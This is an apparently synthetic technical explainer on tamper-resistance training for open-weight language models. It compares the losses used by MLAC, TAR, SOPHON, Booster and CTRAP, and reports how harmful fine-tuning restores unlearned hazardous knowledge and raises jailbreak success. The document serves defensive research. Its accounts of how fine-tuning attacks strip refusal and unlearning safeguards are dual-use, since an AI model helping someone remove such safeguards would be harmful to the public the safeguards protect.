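# What the defender optimizes when training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

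## What does the defender optimize when it trains against a simulated attack?

Tamper-resistance training aims to make a language model hard for outsiders to retrain for harmful purposes after its public release. The developer, called the defender in the literature, repeatedly attacks its own model during training, examines how the attacked copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that later attacks are less effective. Researchers have published several such methods since 2023, which differ mainly in the loss that the defender computes on the attacked copy and tries to minimize.

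The setting is an open-weight language model. The model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without supervision and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data. Honest users fine-tune a model to adapt it to their own field. In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker trains the released weights on harmful data to remove a safeguard or restore a harmful ability.

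Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early case in *Self-Destructing Models* for building a defense into the weights. Licenses and vetted access depend on the developer controlling who has the model, and Meta's Llama weights had leaked online despite a restricted-access policy. Henderson and colleagues therefore argued that developers should assume their weights will become publicly available. A user can also disable the content filter that ships with an open model by deleting a few lines of code.

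### How quickly ordinary safeguards fail

Developers usually protect a model with refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, or unlearning, which suppresses its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Unlearning uses a forget set (data containing the knowledge the defender wants to block) and a retain set (data on which the model must keep performing well).

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how fine-tuning affects unlearning and refusal training in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They tested unlearning with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge; guessing scores 25 percent. The unlearning method RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 31.2 percent. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, post-attack accuracy,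 meaning accuracy on the blocked subject after the attacker has fine-tuned the model, averaged 64.9 percent. With a second method, LLMU, the attacks raised accuracy from 29.9 to 61.3 percent, and in one run the attacker's loss took fewer than 20 steps to fall into the range where the knowledge returns. Fine-tuning also weakened refusal training, raising the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) from 14.7 to 72.5 percent.

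The weakness arises because ordinary safeguard training computes its loss only at the released weights. A model may refuse reliably at one point in weight space and comply a short distance away, and the training loss would not reflect the difference. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tracked a Llama-2 model with refusal training step by step as it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on harmful examples sharply lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including on harmful examples outside the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on a harmless sentiment-classification task raised the same loss slightly. How steeply the loss falls during harmful fine-tuning is a property of the released weights, so a defender can try to change it before release.

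### Who the attacker is

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which the defender commits once, and the attacker then has full access to the weights and picks the data, the training objective and the number of steps. Nobody can defend against an attacker with unlimited means, so each research group assumes limits on the attacker, and these limits differ between groups.

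Tamirisa and colleagues assume limited computing power and give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example. An attacker who could spend a large share of the original training cost, they reason, could train an unprotected model instead. They also leave jailbreak prompts out of the threat model. Henderson and colleagues use training from scratch as their yardstick. For an attacker with n examples of the harmful task, they define the advantage that the released model offers as

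```
advantage(n) = max_f M( f(θ, D_n) ) − max_f M( f(θ_random, D_n) )
```

Here θ denotes the released weights, θ_random randomly initialized weights, D_n the set of n examples, f a fine-tuning procedure that the attacker may choose, and M performance on the harmful task. A perfect defense brings the advantage to zero or below, so the attacker does no better starting from the released weights than from random ones. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which protects image classifiers and image generators, uses the same standard.

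Zloczower and colleagues add that an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and still competent, so a defender can succeed either by blocking the harmful behavior or by making the model lose its general ability if that behavior returns. Booster comes from a different setting, in which a company keeps the weights private and fine-tunes its model on customer uploads, some of them harmful. It still belongs in the comparison because all of its defensive training happens before any customer uploads data, so a developer could also apply it before publishing weights.

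### Cross-entropy and entropy

Two quantities recur in all these methods. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of V tokens. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

```
cross-entropy = −(1/N) · Σ_n log p_n(correct token at position n)
```

Cross-entropy is in nats when it uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to every correct token, and it has no upper limit because the probability of a correct token can be arbitrarily close to zero. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful text lowers the model's cross-entropy on that text.

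Entropy measures how spread out the predicted distribution is, whichever token is correct:

```
entropy = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)
```

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution has a maximum of log V, where V is the vocabulary size. The model reaches it by giving every token the same probability. For Llama-3-8B, with 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76 nats.

A model can have high cross-entropy and low entropy if it is confident in the wrong token. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that puts 97 percent on a wrong token and 1 percent on each of the others has a cross-entropy of 4.61 nats but an entropy of only 0.17. A model that spreads its probability evenly has 1.39 nats of each. A defender who raises the attacker's cross-entropy and one who raises entropy therefore train toward different models, even though both make the harmful text harder to predict.

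### The general objective

Tamirisa and colleagues state the defender's problem in a form that covers most of the field. Their method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, and it looks for weights θ that solve

```
min over θ:   λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ]  +  λ_retain · L_retain(θ)
```

Here, attack(θ) denotes the weights a simulated attacker gets by fine-tuning from θ, and E is an average over simulated attacks, which differ, for example, in their harmful data. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which the defender computes on the attacked weights and wants to be low. If the defender wants some quantity, such as entropy, to be high after the attack, L_TR is that quantity with a minus sign. L_retain is the retain loss, which preserves the model's useful abilities. The defender computes it on θ itself, the weights that will be publicly released. The two λ factors set the relative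 importance of the terms. For biosecurity, TAR set λ to 4 for the tamper-resistance term and 1 for the retain term.

The simulated attacker always lowers cross-entropy on harmful data, but the defender can score the result with an entirely different loss instead of reversing the sign of the attacker's. Tamirisa and colleagues present this freedom to choose the loss as the new element in their method.

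The formula also has a gap. Neither term rewards the released weights for being safe before any attack takes place. TAR fills the gap with an initial safeguard, an ordinary unlearning or refusal step that comes before the rest of the training; without it, the model answered 47.3 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly at release, against 28.1 percent with it. Other methods write the missing requirement into the objective. Zloczower and colleagues allow for it in what they call the look-ahead template:

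```
L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′),   where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)
```

L_align contains a safety part (refusal of harmful requests) and a capability part, both computed on the released weights. D_h is harmful data, θ′ is the attacked copy, and R plays the role of L_TR. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses by the form of their losses and placed six under this template, one of them in combination with another template. A seventh, AntiDote, appears under it in their discussion but under a different heading in their table. SOPHON is not among the fifteen, though its objective has the same form. The other three templates don't simulate a fine-tuning run. In these, the defender trains for stability under small bounded disturbances, removes harmful information from the model's internal activations, or ties harmful learning directly to a loss of ability. Zloczower and colleagues object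 that all four templates rely on limited assumptions about the attacker, and that nothing holds a real attacker to those assumptions once the weights are public.

### One step of training

The defender solves this problem approximately with two nested loops. The inner loop simulates the attack with a short run of fine-tuning on harmful data. In the outer loop, the defender updates the original weights. A single outer step in TAR goes as follows.

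1. The defender copies the current weights θ. The copy is θ_0.
2. The inner loop fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for K steps, lowering cross-entropy as an attacker would. The copy passes through the weights θ_1, θ_2 and so on up to θ_K, and this sequence is the attack trajectory.
3. The defender computes the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, using text from the blocked subject that the simulated attacker did not train on.
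4. The defender takes the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in weight space that changes it fastest, and stores it for use on the original weights θ. The copy has then served its purpose.
5. The defender computes the gradient of the retain loss on θ, adds the two gradients with their λ weights, and moves θ one small step against the sum.

The next outer step begins from the new θ and a fresh copy of it. TAR's developers repeated the cycle 750 times for each blocked subject, with K = 64.

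Computing the exact gradient for step 4 requires differentiating through each inner step with respect to the original weights. This involves second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. Most methods therefore use a first-order approximation, which takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights as though the attack had added a fixed offset.

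Booster (Huang et al.) uses the simplest form of the approximation because its inner loop has a single step. It computes three gradients: one on refusals of harmful prompts, one on harmful answers at the original weights, and one on harmful answers after the simulated step. The update uses the first gradient plus a multiple of the difference between the second and the third.

In the outer step, Deng and colleagues alternate between the two aims instead of adding them together, updating the weights first for resistance and then for ordinary performance. Henderson and colleagues' method, MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring), also trains the simulated attacker. In their experiment, they trained a small language model to classify the professions in short biographies while resisting attempts to make it identify gender. Throughout this training, they kept adapting the attacker's output layer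 and learning rate to make the attack stronger.

### What the defender measures, and at which moments

The notation L_TR(attack(θ)) hides two separate choices. The defender decides what to measure on the attacked weights, and also decides at which points of the attack to measure it. A common form makes the separation visible:

```
tamper-resistance term = γ_0 · m(θ_0) + γ_1 · m(θ_1) + … + γ_K · m(θ_K)
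```

The function m is the measured quantity, with its sign chosen so that a lower sum is better for the defender. The weights γ_0 to γ_K set how much each moment counts, and the defender ignores any moment whose weight is zero.

In MLAC, m is the negative of the cross-entropy on the harmful task, and every step after the first copy counts equally. SOPHON also sums over every inner step, but with adjustable weights and a different loss. In practice, TAR scores several points along an attack, although its formula appears to score only the end. To save computation, Tamirisa and colleagues treat each stopping point along one 64-step run as a separate attack and score a subset of those points, for instance every fourth. Averaging over attacks that differ only in when they stop is the same as averaging over moments, so the second choice, which moments to score, is easy to miss inside the E of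 the general objective.

In Booster, m is the harmful cross-entropy, with a weight of +1 before the simulated step and −1 after it, so the sum equals the fall in harmful loss over that step. This term gives the same score to a model whose harmful loss stays at 4 nats and one whose harmful loss stays at 0.5 nats, and only the separate refusal loss distinguishes them.

The measured quantity need not involve harmful text. *CTRAP* (2025), by Biao Yi and colleagues, aims to make an attacked model collapse. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the defender simulates one harmful step and then trains the resulting weights to produce a fixed error token on general dialogue.

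Published comparisons often change both choices at once, along with other parts of the method. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to language models to compare it with TAR, their version measured a different loss and also kept SOPHON's alternating updates, so the results cannot show which difference mattered. Their comparison of entropy with cross-entropy inside TAR is more informative about the choice of loss. The table lists TAR twice because it uses one loss to block knowledge and another to protect refusals.

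| Defense | What the defender measures on the attacked weights | At which moments |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC, from Henderson and colleagues | Cross-entropy on the harmful task, to be raised | Every inner step, with equal weight |
| SOPHON, from Deng and colleagues | For classifiers, the probability of the correct label or the distance from a uniform output; for image generators, the size of the predicted noise; all to be lowered | Every inner step (50 by default), with adjustable weights |
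| TAR for blocked knowledge, from Tamirisa and colleagues | Entropy on the blocked subject, to be raised | A subset of points along a 64-step attack |
| TAR for refusal, from Tamirisa and colleagues | Preference for a refusal over a harmful answer, to be raised | Points along a 64-step attack |
| Booster, from Huang and colleagues | Harmful cross-entropy, whose fall is to be small | Before and after one step |
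| *CTRAP* | Production of a fixed error token on general dialogue, to be made likely | After one step |

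## What happens when the defender maximizes the attacker's loss?

The most direct tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Henderson and colleagues used it in MLAC, which they first presented at a workshop in 2022. MLAC is now mostly of historical interest. *TamperBench* (2026), which re-implements defenses to test them, includes TAR and Booster but not MLAC. MLAC's objective still matters because both SOPHON's and TAR's developers chose their losses partly to avoid its faults.

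### How MLAC trains the model and its attacker

Henderson and colleagues divide the model into a body and small output layers called heads. The body turns a text into a list of numbers, and a head turns those numbers into a prediction. One head is for the desired task and another is for the harmful task. The defender wants to protect the body's weights, θ.

In each outer step, the inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the body, together with the harmful head, for K steps on harmful data. After every inner step k, the defender measures ℓ_h(k), the attacked model's cross-entropy on a separate batch of harmful data. The defender also measures ℓ_d, the cross-entropy on the desired task before any attack. The update to the body is then

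```
θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ [ ℓ_d − (1/K) · Σ_k ℓ_h(k) ]
```

Here η is the outer step size and ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to θ. Because of the minus sign, the update performs gradient ascent on the average harmful loss. Without the retain loss ℓ_d, the defender could raise the harmful loss by wrecking the entire network. In the notation of the general objective, both λ factors equal 1.

A second update trains the attacker. Its parameters φ are the harmful head's starting weights and the learning rate of the inner loop, meaning the size of the attacker's steps:

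```
φ ← φ − η_h · ∇_φ [ (1/K) · Σ_k ℓ_h(k) ]
```

Both updates use the same average harmful loss, but one changes the body to raise it and the other changes the attacker's parameters to lower it. The second update matters because a badly configured attacker is easy to beat. If the simulated learning rate were too small for the attacker to learn anything in K steps, the harmful loss would stay high whatever the defender did to the body, and a real attacker with a better learning rate would overcome the defense.

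### Flipped labels and calibration

Maximizing the attacker's cross-entropy can leave the model useful to the attacker when the harmful task has only two possible answers, as in Henderson and colleagues' gender identification experiment. Suppose the attacked model gives 99 percent probability to the wrong label for every biography. Its cross-entropy is 4.61 nats, which would be a great success under MLAC's objective. But anyone who swaps the two labels gets a classifier that is always right, with a cross-entropy of 0.01 nats.

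A model that can't distinguish gender and gives each label 50 percent has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that picks a label at random with 99 percent confidence averages about 2.3 nats. The loss is highest for a model that can tell the genders apart perfectly and confidently gives the opposite answer. A defender who only maximizes the loss may therefore preserve the harmful ability with its answers reversed.

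Henderson and colleagues answer this with a step they call calibration. The model's logits are its raw scores for the possible labels, before it converts them into probabilities. After each inner step, the defender finds the matrix W, with every entry between −1 and 1, that minimizes the cross-entropy on the harmful batch when it multiplies the logits. The defender uses this minimized loss as ℓ_h(k). If the model has flipped its labels, W swaps the scores back, the corrected loss falls close to zero, and the defender gains nothing from the flip.

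Henderson and colleagues present calibration as a way to strengthen the simulated attacker, but it also caps the loss. The matrix W can be all zeros, which gives both labels a probability of 50 percent. Because W is chosen to minimize the loss on the batch, the corrected loss can never exceed log 2. It reaches that maximum when the model's outputs are no help in predicting the labels, which is what the defender wants. When the best W is zero, the gradient that reaches the body is also zero, so the ascent can stop there.

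### Blocking gender identification in a small model

Henderson and colleagues ran their experiment on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession (the desired task) and gender (the harmful one). In the original texts, even a model with random initial weights learned to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples. Pretraining gave almost no advantage for a defense to remove, so the researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

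Henderson and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's BERT language model, for 50,000 outer steps of MLAC, then attacked it with datasets of 20 to 200 labeled biographies. For each attack, a search program ran 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and the layers that stayed fixed. The attacker picked the trial with the highest accuracy on the full evaluation set. Someone with only 20 labeled examples would not have that set, but Henderson and colleagues let the attacker use it to make the test harder for the defense. They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and data samples.

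MLAC with 16 inner steps reduced the attacker's accuracy to almost that of a randomly initialized model after the same kind of attack. This held for every dataset size, even though the attacker could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps. The randomly initialized model still learns something from 200 examples, and accuracy in the paper's plots runs from roughly 55 to 80 percent. The defense came close to meeting the standard set by Henderson and colleagues, that an attacker should gain nothing by starting from the released weights.

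They also tested adversarial censoring, an older technique from Edwards and Storkey that is equivalent to MLAC with zero inner steps and no calibration. The defender trains the body so that a head on top of it cannot predict gender, but never simulates fine-tuning. Censoring had no visible effect on what the attacker achieved afterwards. Calibration improved blocking slightly on average across the different inner-loop lengths. The defended model could still classify professions, and did so better than an ordinary BERT-tiny that had learned the task from a few examples.

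Removing the inner loop removed the effect, which is good evidence that simulating the attack matters. The evidence about the loss is weaker, since Henderson and colleagues compared no alternative to cross-entropy on the attacked weights. The attacker also had little data, whereas a typical attacker in TAR's tests takes 500 steps with 64 examples each, or 32,000 examples counting repeats. Henderson and colleagues defined a separate measure for attackers who have plenty of data and want to save computing power, but left testing it to later work. They also left open whether honest users could still fine-tune the model for new tasks, and they assumed that the defender knows the harmful task in advance and has data for it.

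### Why the ascent has no natural end

Problems with this loss become clearer from its gradient. Let z_i be the logit for token i and c the correct token. The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and cross-entropy at one position follows from it:

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

To see how L responds to one logit z_i, take the two terms separately. The first, −z_c, contributes −1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i. Together they give

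```
∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i
```

where y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is simply the prediction minus the truth. The table gives its value at the correct token's logit.

| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy, in nats | Gradient at the correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | −0.9999 |

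The gradient of this loss fades as the correct token's probability approaches one, so training settles for an attacker, who minimizes the loss. For a defender who maximizes it, the gradient is weak while the model still gives the correct token high probability, grows as the model gets worse, and stays near its maximum once the correct token has almost no probability. From then on, each additional unit of distance between the correct logit and the others adds about one nat to the loss, without limit.

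Deng and colleagues avoided cross-entropy in SOPHON's outer loop because its gradient grows as the defender pushes the loss up. They argued that for an optimization to converge stably, the gradient should shrink as the defender gets closer to the goal, so they used losses whose gradients shrink as the model gets worse.

The length of the gradient at the logits can't exceed the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The trouble is that the gradient stays roughly constant in size and never dies out, so it keeps changing the weights. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this for a simple linear classifier that has already forgotten an example. Each further ascent step on that example changes the weights by an amount proportional to the input, so their distance from the starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps.

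Zhang and colleagues then ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model must forget biographies of fictitious authors. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero. Its forgetting, which they judged against a model never trained on those biographies, improved briefly and then also deteriorated, and the model ended up producing gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

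*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a feedforward network's cross-entropy grows without bound under gradient ascent, its logits must too. The weights of the last layer then grow without bound if the inputs to that layer stay bounded; otherwise, the gradients on the network's weights grow without bound at some steps. The proof covers only ascent without a retain loss, but the weights still grew excessively in experiments that added one. The experimental result is more worrying for a defender, since every tamper-resistance method also trains on a retain loss and might rely on it to keep the model stable.

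Both groups kept ascent and tried to tame it. Garg and colleagues leave the cross-entropy unchanged but pass the trainable changes to the weights through a bounded function, such as a sine, so that they can't grow indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues change the loss. With p for the model's current probability of the text to be forgotten and p_ref for its probability before unlearning, their loss is

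```
L_NPO = (2/β) · log( 1 + (p / p_ref)^β )
```

where β is a positive constant. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, this would be gradient ascent. With it, the gradient equals the ascent gradient multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero as p falls. For β = 1, a text whose probability has dropped to one percent of its original value gets only about 2 percent of the full push. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the model moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than under plain ascent. Not everyone regards this as a cure. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) still lists their method among those that lead to uncontrolled optimization and serious loss of useful ability.

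These results come from ordinary unlearning, without a simulated attack. In tamper-resistance training, the inner loop lowers the harmful loss before each outer step, and its gradient is largest when the model is most wrong. That could limit the ascent. However, only the defender's changes carry over from one outer step to the next, so the harmful loss can keep rising if K inner steps can't undo the changes that have accumulated.

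A defender can also raise the attacker's loss without performing gradient ascent on it. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), minimizes cross-entropy on safe answers at both the current weights and the attacked ones. Although the defender's loss contains no term for harmful answers, the harmful loss during the simulated attack was higher than for a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. PATCHER's developers found this surprising. They suspect that training for safe answers on the attacked weights implicitly raises the harmful loss along the paths that attacks take. Part of the reason may be that the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so a safe answer can only become more likely if others become less likely. Minimizing the loss on safe answers also tapers off by itself, because the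 logit gradient p − y goes to zero as those answers become certain.

### Ascent in a large language model

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC from a two-label task to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which chooses among 128,256 tokens at every position. They call their version MLAC-AR, for autoregressive, because the model predicts text one token at a time. The simulated attacker fine-tunes on text from the blocked subject, and the defender maximizes the attacker's cross-entropy. Training diverged across a variety of settings. They then clamped the cross-entropy at log V, where V is the vocabulary size, so that any loss above 11.76 nats counts as 11.76. Above that ceiling the gradient is zero, so the defender stops trying to raise the loss.

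The choice of ceiling makes sense, since log V is the cross-entropy of a model that gives every token the same probability, whatever the text. With only two possible answers, it equals the log 2 that calibration imposed in the original MLAC. But calibration corrects systematic errors before computing the loss, so a confidently inverted answer gets a low loss, whereas clamping only caps the reward. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 128,256 and puts all the rest on one wrong token also has a cross-entropy of 11.76, while its entropy is about 0.0001 nats. *Unlearners Can Lie* points out that a model can make the correct token improbable by lowering that token's logit or by raising the logits of others, and the clamp favors neither.

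But calibration can't fully explain MLAC's stability in 2022. Henderson and colleagues also trained versions without calibration, which kept their accuracy on professions and blocked gender identification only slightly less well. Unlimited ascent on two labels in a tiny model may do less harm than ascent on every token of a text in a model with eight billion weights.

The table shows MLAC-AR's accuracy after clamping, in percent. General accuracy comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with subjects close to the blocked one left out. Accuracy on the blocked subject comes from WMDP, and the last column averages it over the attacks. Guessing scores 25 on both tests.

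| Blocked subject | Model | General accuracy before attack | Blocked subject before attack | Blocked subject after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | MLAC-AR | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | No defense | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | MLAC-AR | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | No defense | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
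| | MLAC-AR | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

In biosecurity, the attacks brought MLAC-AR about halfway back to the accuracy of the undefended model, and the defense had already lowered general accuracy by 18 points. MLAC-AR did best in chemical security, where the attacks raised accuracy by only 3.7 points. Its low cybersecurity score after the attacks is weak evidence of tamper resistance, because its general accuracy had fallen to 36.0, just 11 points above guessing. A model in that state would do badly on cybersecurity questions whether or not it resisted the attacks.

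TAR scores better than MLAC-AR in every cell, but the table can't show that its entropy loss is the reason, because Tamirisa and colleagues tuned the two methods separately. TAR's outer loop used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its tamper-resistance weight was 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security. For MLAC-AR, they report trying many settings but not which ones they used. When they lowered TAR's biosecurity weight from 4 to 1 and kept the entropy loss, general accuracy rose 7.8 points, from 54.7 to 62.5, which is more than the 5.6 points that separate TAR from MLAC-AR in that subject. The 15.4-point gap in post-attack accuracy is harder to attribute to this weight alone, because the same change moved TAR's post-attack accuracy by less than 5 points.

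Tamirisa and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by swapping one loss for the other within TAR. Clamped cross-entropy no longer diverged, but the defender raised the simulated attacker's loss only at the start of the attack, and the loss stayed low in later steps.

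## What changes when the defender makes the outputs as random as possible?

The other loss in that comparison was entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues kept the simulated attacker the same and changed only the defender's loss on the attacked copy. Under the entropy loss, the defender adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy spreads its probability as evenly as possible over the vocabulary at every position. A copy that did this perfectly would write random tokens whenever the blocked subject came up.

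### A target with a fixed limit

Entropy enters the tamper-resistance loss with a minus sign. At one position, with p_i for the probability of token i,

```
L_TR = −H(p) = Σ_i p_i · log p_i
```

and the defender averages this over all positions. Minimizing this loss is the same as pulling the model's distribution p toward the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the V tokens a probability of 1/V. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Here it comes to

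```
KL(p ‖ u) = Σ_i p_i · log( p_i / (1/V) )
          = Σ_i p_i · log p_i + log V
          = log V − H(p)
```

Since log V is a constant, raising the entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the entropy can't exceed log V, which is 11.76 nats for Llama-3's vocabulary. The defender therefore doesn't need a clamp like the one in MLAC-AR. The entropy loss also doesn't depend on the correct token, so the defender can compute it on any text from the blocked subject.

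The gradient follows from the softmax function. Raising the logit z_i by a small amount changes p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and every other probability p_j at a rate of −p_i·p_j. Putting these rates into the derivative of the entropy gives

```
∂H/∂z_i = −Σ_j (log p_j + 1) · ∂p_j/∂z_i
        = −p_i · ( log p_i + H )
```

The "+1" drops out because the probabilities add up to 1, so their changes cancel. A defender who raises the entropy lowers the logits of tokens whose probability p_i is above exp(−H) and raises the logits of tokens below that threshold. At the uniform distribution, every log p_i equals −log V and H equals log V, so the gradient is zero for every token and training has a natural stopping point.

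### Four tokens

The earlier four-token example also shows how differently the two losses affect the same output. The last two columns of the table give the direction and size of the push on the correct token's logit when the defender raises each quantity.

| Model's output | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Push when raising cross-entropy | Push when raising entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on the correct token, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
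| 0.97 on a wrong token, 0.01 on each of the others | 4.61 | 0.17 | −0.99 | +0.04 |
| 0.25 on every token | 1.39 | 1.39 | −0.75 | 0 |

Entropy is the same in the first two rows, although only the first model predicts the correct answer. In the third row, the output is already uniform, so a defender who raises entropy would stop there, while one who raises cross-entropy would keep lowering the correct token's probability and make the output less uniform.

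The second row also shows a drawback. Raising the entropy of a confidently wrong output makes the correct token more likely, which lowers the attacker's cross-entropy from 4.61 to 1.39 nats. But a uniform output no longer depends on the text, so the attacker can't recover the right answers by rearranging it, as they could by swapping the labels in MLAC's two-label task. The drawback is smaller for a real language model, since a uniform output over 128,256 tokens still has a cross-entropy of 11.76 nats on any text.

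High entropy guarantees high cross-entropy only when the entropy is close to its maximum, log V. Suppose a model with Llama-3's vocabulary gives the correct token a probability of 30 percent and spreads the other 70 percent evenly over the remaining tokens. Its entropy is 8.84 nats, three quarters of the maximum, but its cross-entropy is only 1.20 nats, so it has learned a good deal about the text. A high average entropy is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has learned nothing, unless it is very near log V.

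Training can become unstable even when the loss has a fixed limit. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) added an entropy term to the ordinary fine-tuning of a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, to keep its answers varied for a later stage of training rather than to defend it. When the term had a weight of 0.08 or more, some predictions became nearly uniform and training became unstable. Lower weights could do harm too. On three tests outside mathematics, adding the term to every token reduced average accuracy from 51.3 to 50.4 percent, while adding it only to the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy raised accuracy to 52.3 percent. The paper attributes the drop, which is only about a point, to factual tokens such as names and numbers, where a model should be certain. A defender wants this kind of damage only in the blocked subject, and the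 entropy loss cannot confine it there by itself.

### SOPHON's alternatives to cross-entropy

At about the same time, Deng and colleagues also looked for a loss that settles, working with image models. When they maximized cross-entropy in the outer loop, the loss sometimes jumped, diverged or became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation. They show five such failures but give no failure rate, so it's hard to tell how often a careful defender would run into them.

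For classifiers, they propose two replacements. The first, inverse cross-entropy, is

```
L_ICE = −log( 1 − p_c )

gradient at the correct label's logit:   p_c
gradient at any other label's logit:     −p_i · p_c / (1 − p_c)
```

where p_c is the probability of the correct label. The defender minimizes this loss, and both gradients shrink to zero as p_c does. In the four-token example, the confidently wrong output has an inverse cross-entropy of only 0.01, with a gradient of 0.01 at the correct token, so the defender is practically finished. Inverse cross-entropy therefore cures the instability but keeps the other fault of maximizing cross-entropy. Its minimum is any output that rules out the correct label, including one that is certain of a particular wrong label.

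The second replacement pushes the output toward uniform. With C for the number of labels,

```
L_KLU = KL(u ‖ p) = −(1/C) · Σ_j log( C · p_j )

gradient at the logit of label i:   p_i − 1/C
```

This gradient is the cross-entropy gradient with the true label replaced by an even split across all labels, and it is zero when the output is uniform. Deng and colleagues point out that the uniform-output loss needs no labels, so it suppresses every classification task on the images in question. Inverse cross-entropy suppresses only the task whose labels the defender supplies. For example, a defender could use inverse cross-entropy to stop a model from identifying race in photographs of faces while leaving other uses of face images intact.

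SOPHON's uniform-output loss and TAR's entropy loss both reach their minimum at the uniform distribution, but SOPHON uses KL(u ‖ p) and TAR uses KL(p ‖ u). The difference matters when the model's output is far from uniform. The table continues the four-token example and gives the size of the push on the most likely token's logit, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other three tokens.

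| Probability of the most likely token | Push from KL(p ‖ u), as in TAR | Push from KL(u ‖ p), as in SOPHON |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.75 |

Near the uniform output, the entropy loss, KL(p ‖ u), and SOPHON's loss, KL(u ‖ p), behave almost alike. They differ where the attacked model puts nearly all its probability on one token. There the entropy gradient fades, which leaves the defender little signal, while SOPHON's gradient stays strong but comes from a loss with no upper bound. This is because KL(u ‖ p) averages the log probability of every token, so it grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero, whereas KL(p ‖ u) can never exceed log V.

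For image generators, Deng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise in a corrupted picture and remove it. An attacker trains the model by reducing the squared error of its noise predictions. Maximizing that error failed in the same ways as maximizing cross-entropy, so they instead minimized the squared size of the predicted noise. A model that predicts no noise can't clean up any picture, and the gradient of this loss, twice the prediction, shrinks to zero as the prediction does.

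All three new losses trained smoothly. In more than 200 runs with the two classifier losses, Deng and colleagues saw no instability.

### SOPHON's results on images

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, an image classifier, on ten easy categories of photographs called ImageNette and tried to keep it from learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 also has ten categories, so guessing scores 10 percent. The defender and the attacker each had half of the CIFAR-10 training images. The simulated attackers used a range of learning rates and batch sizes, and some started with a freshly initialized final layer.

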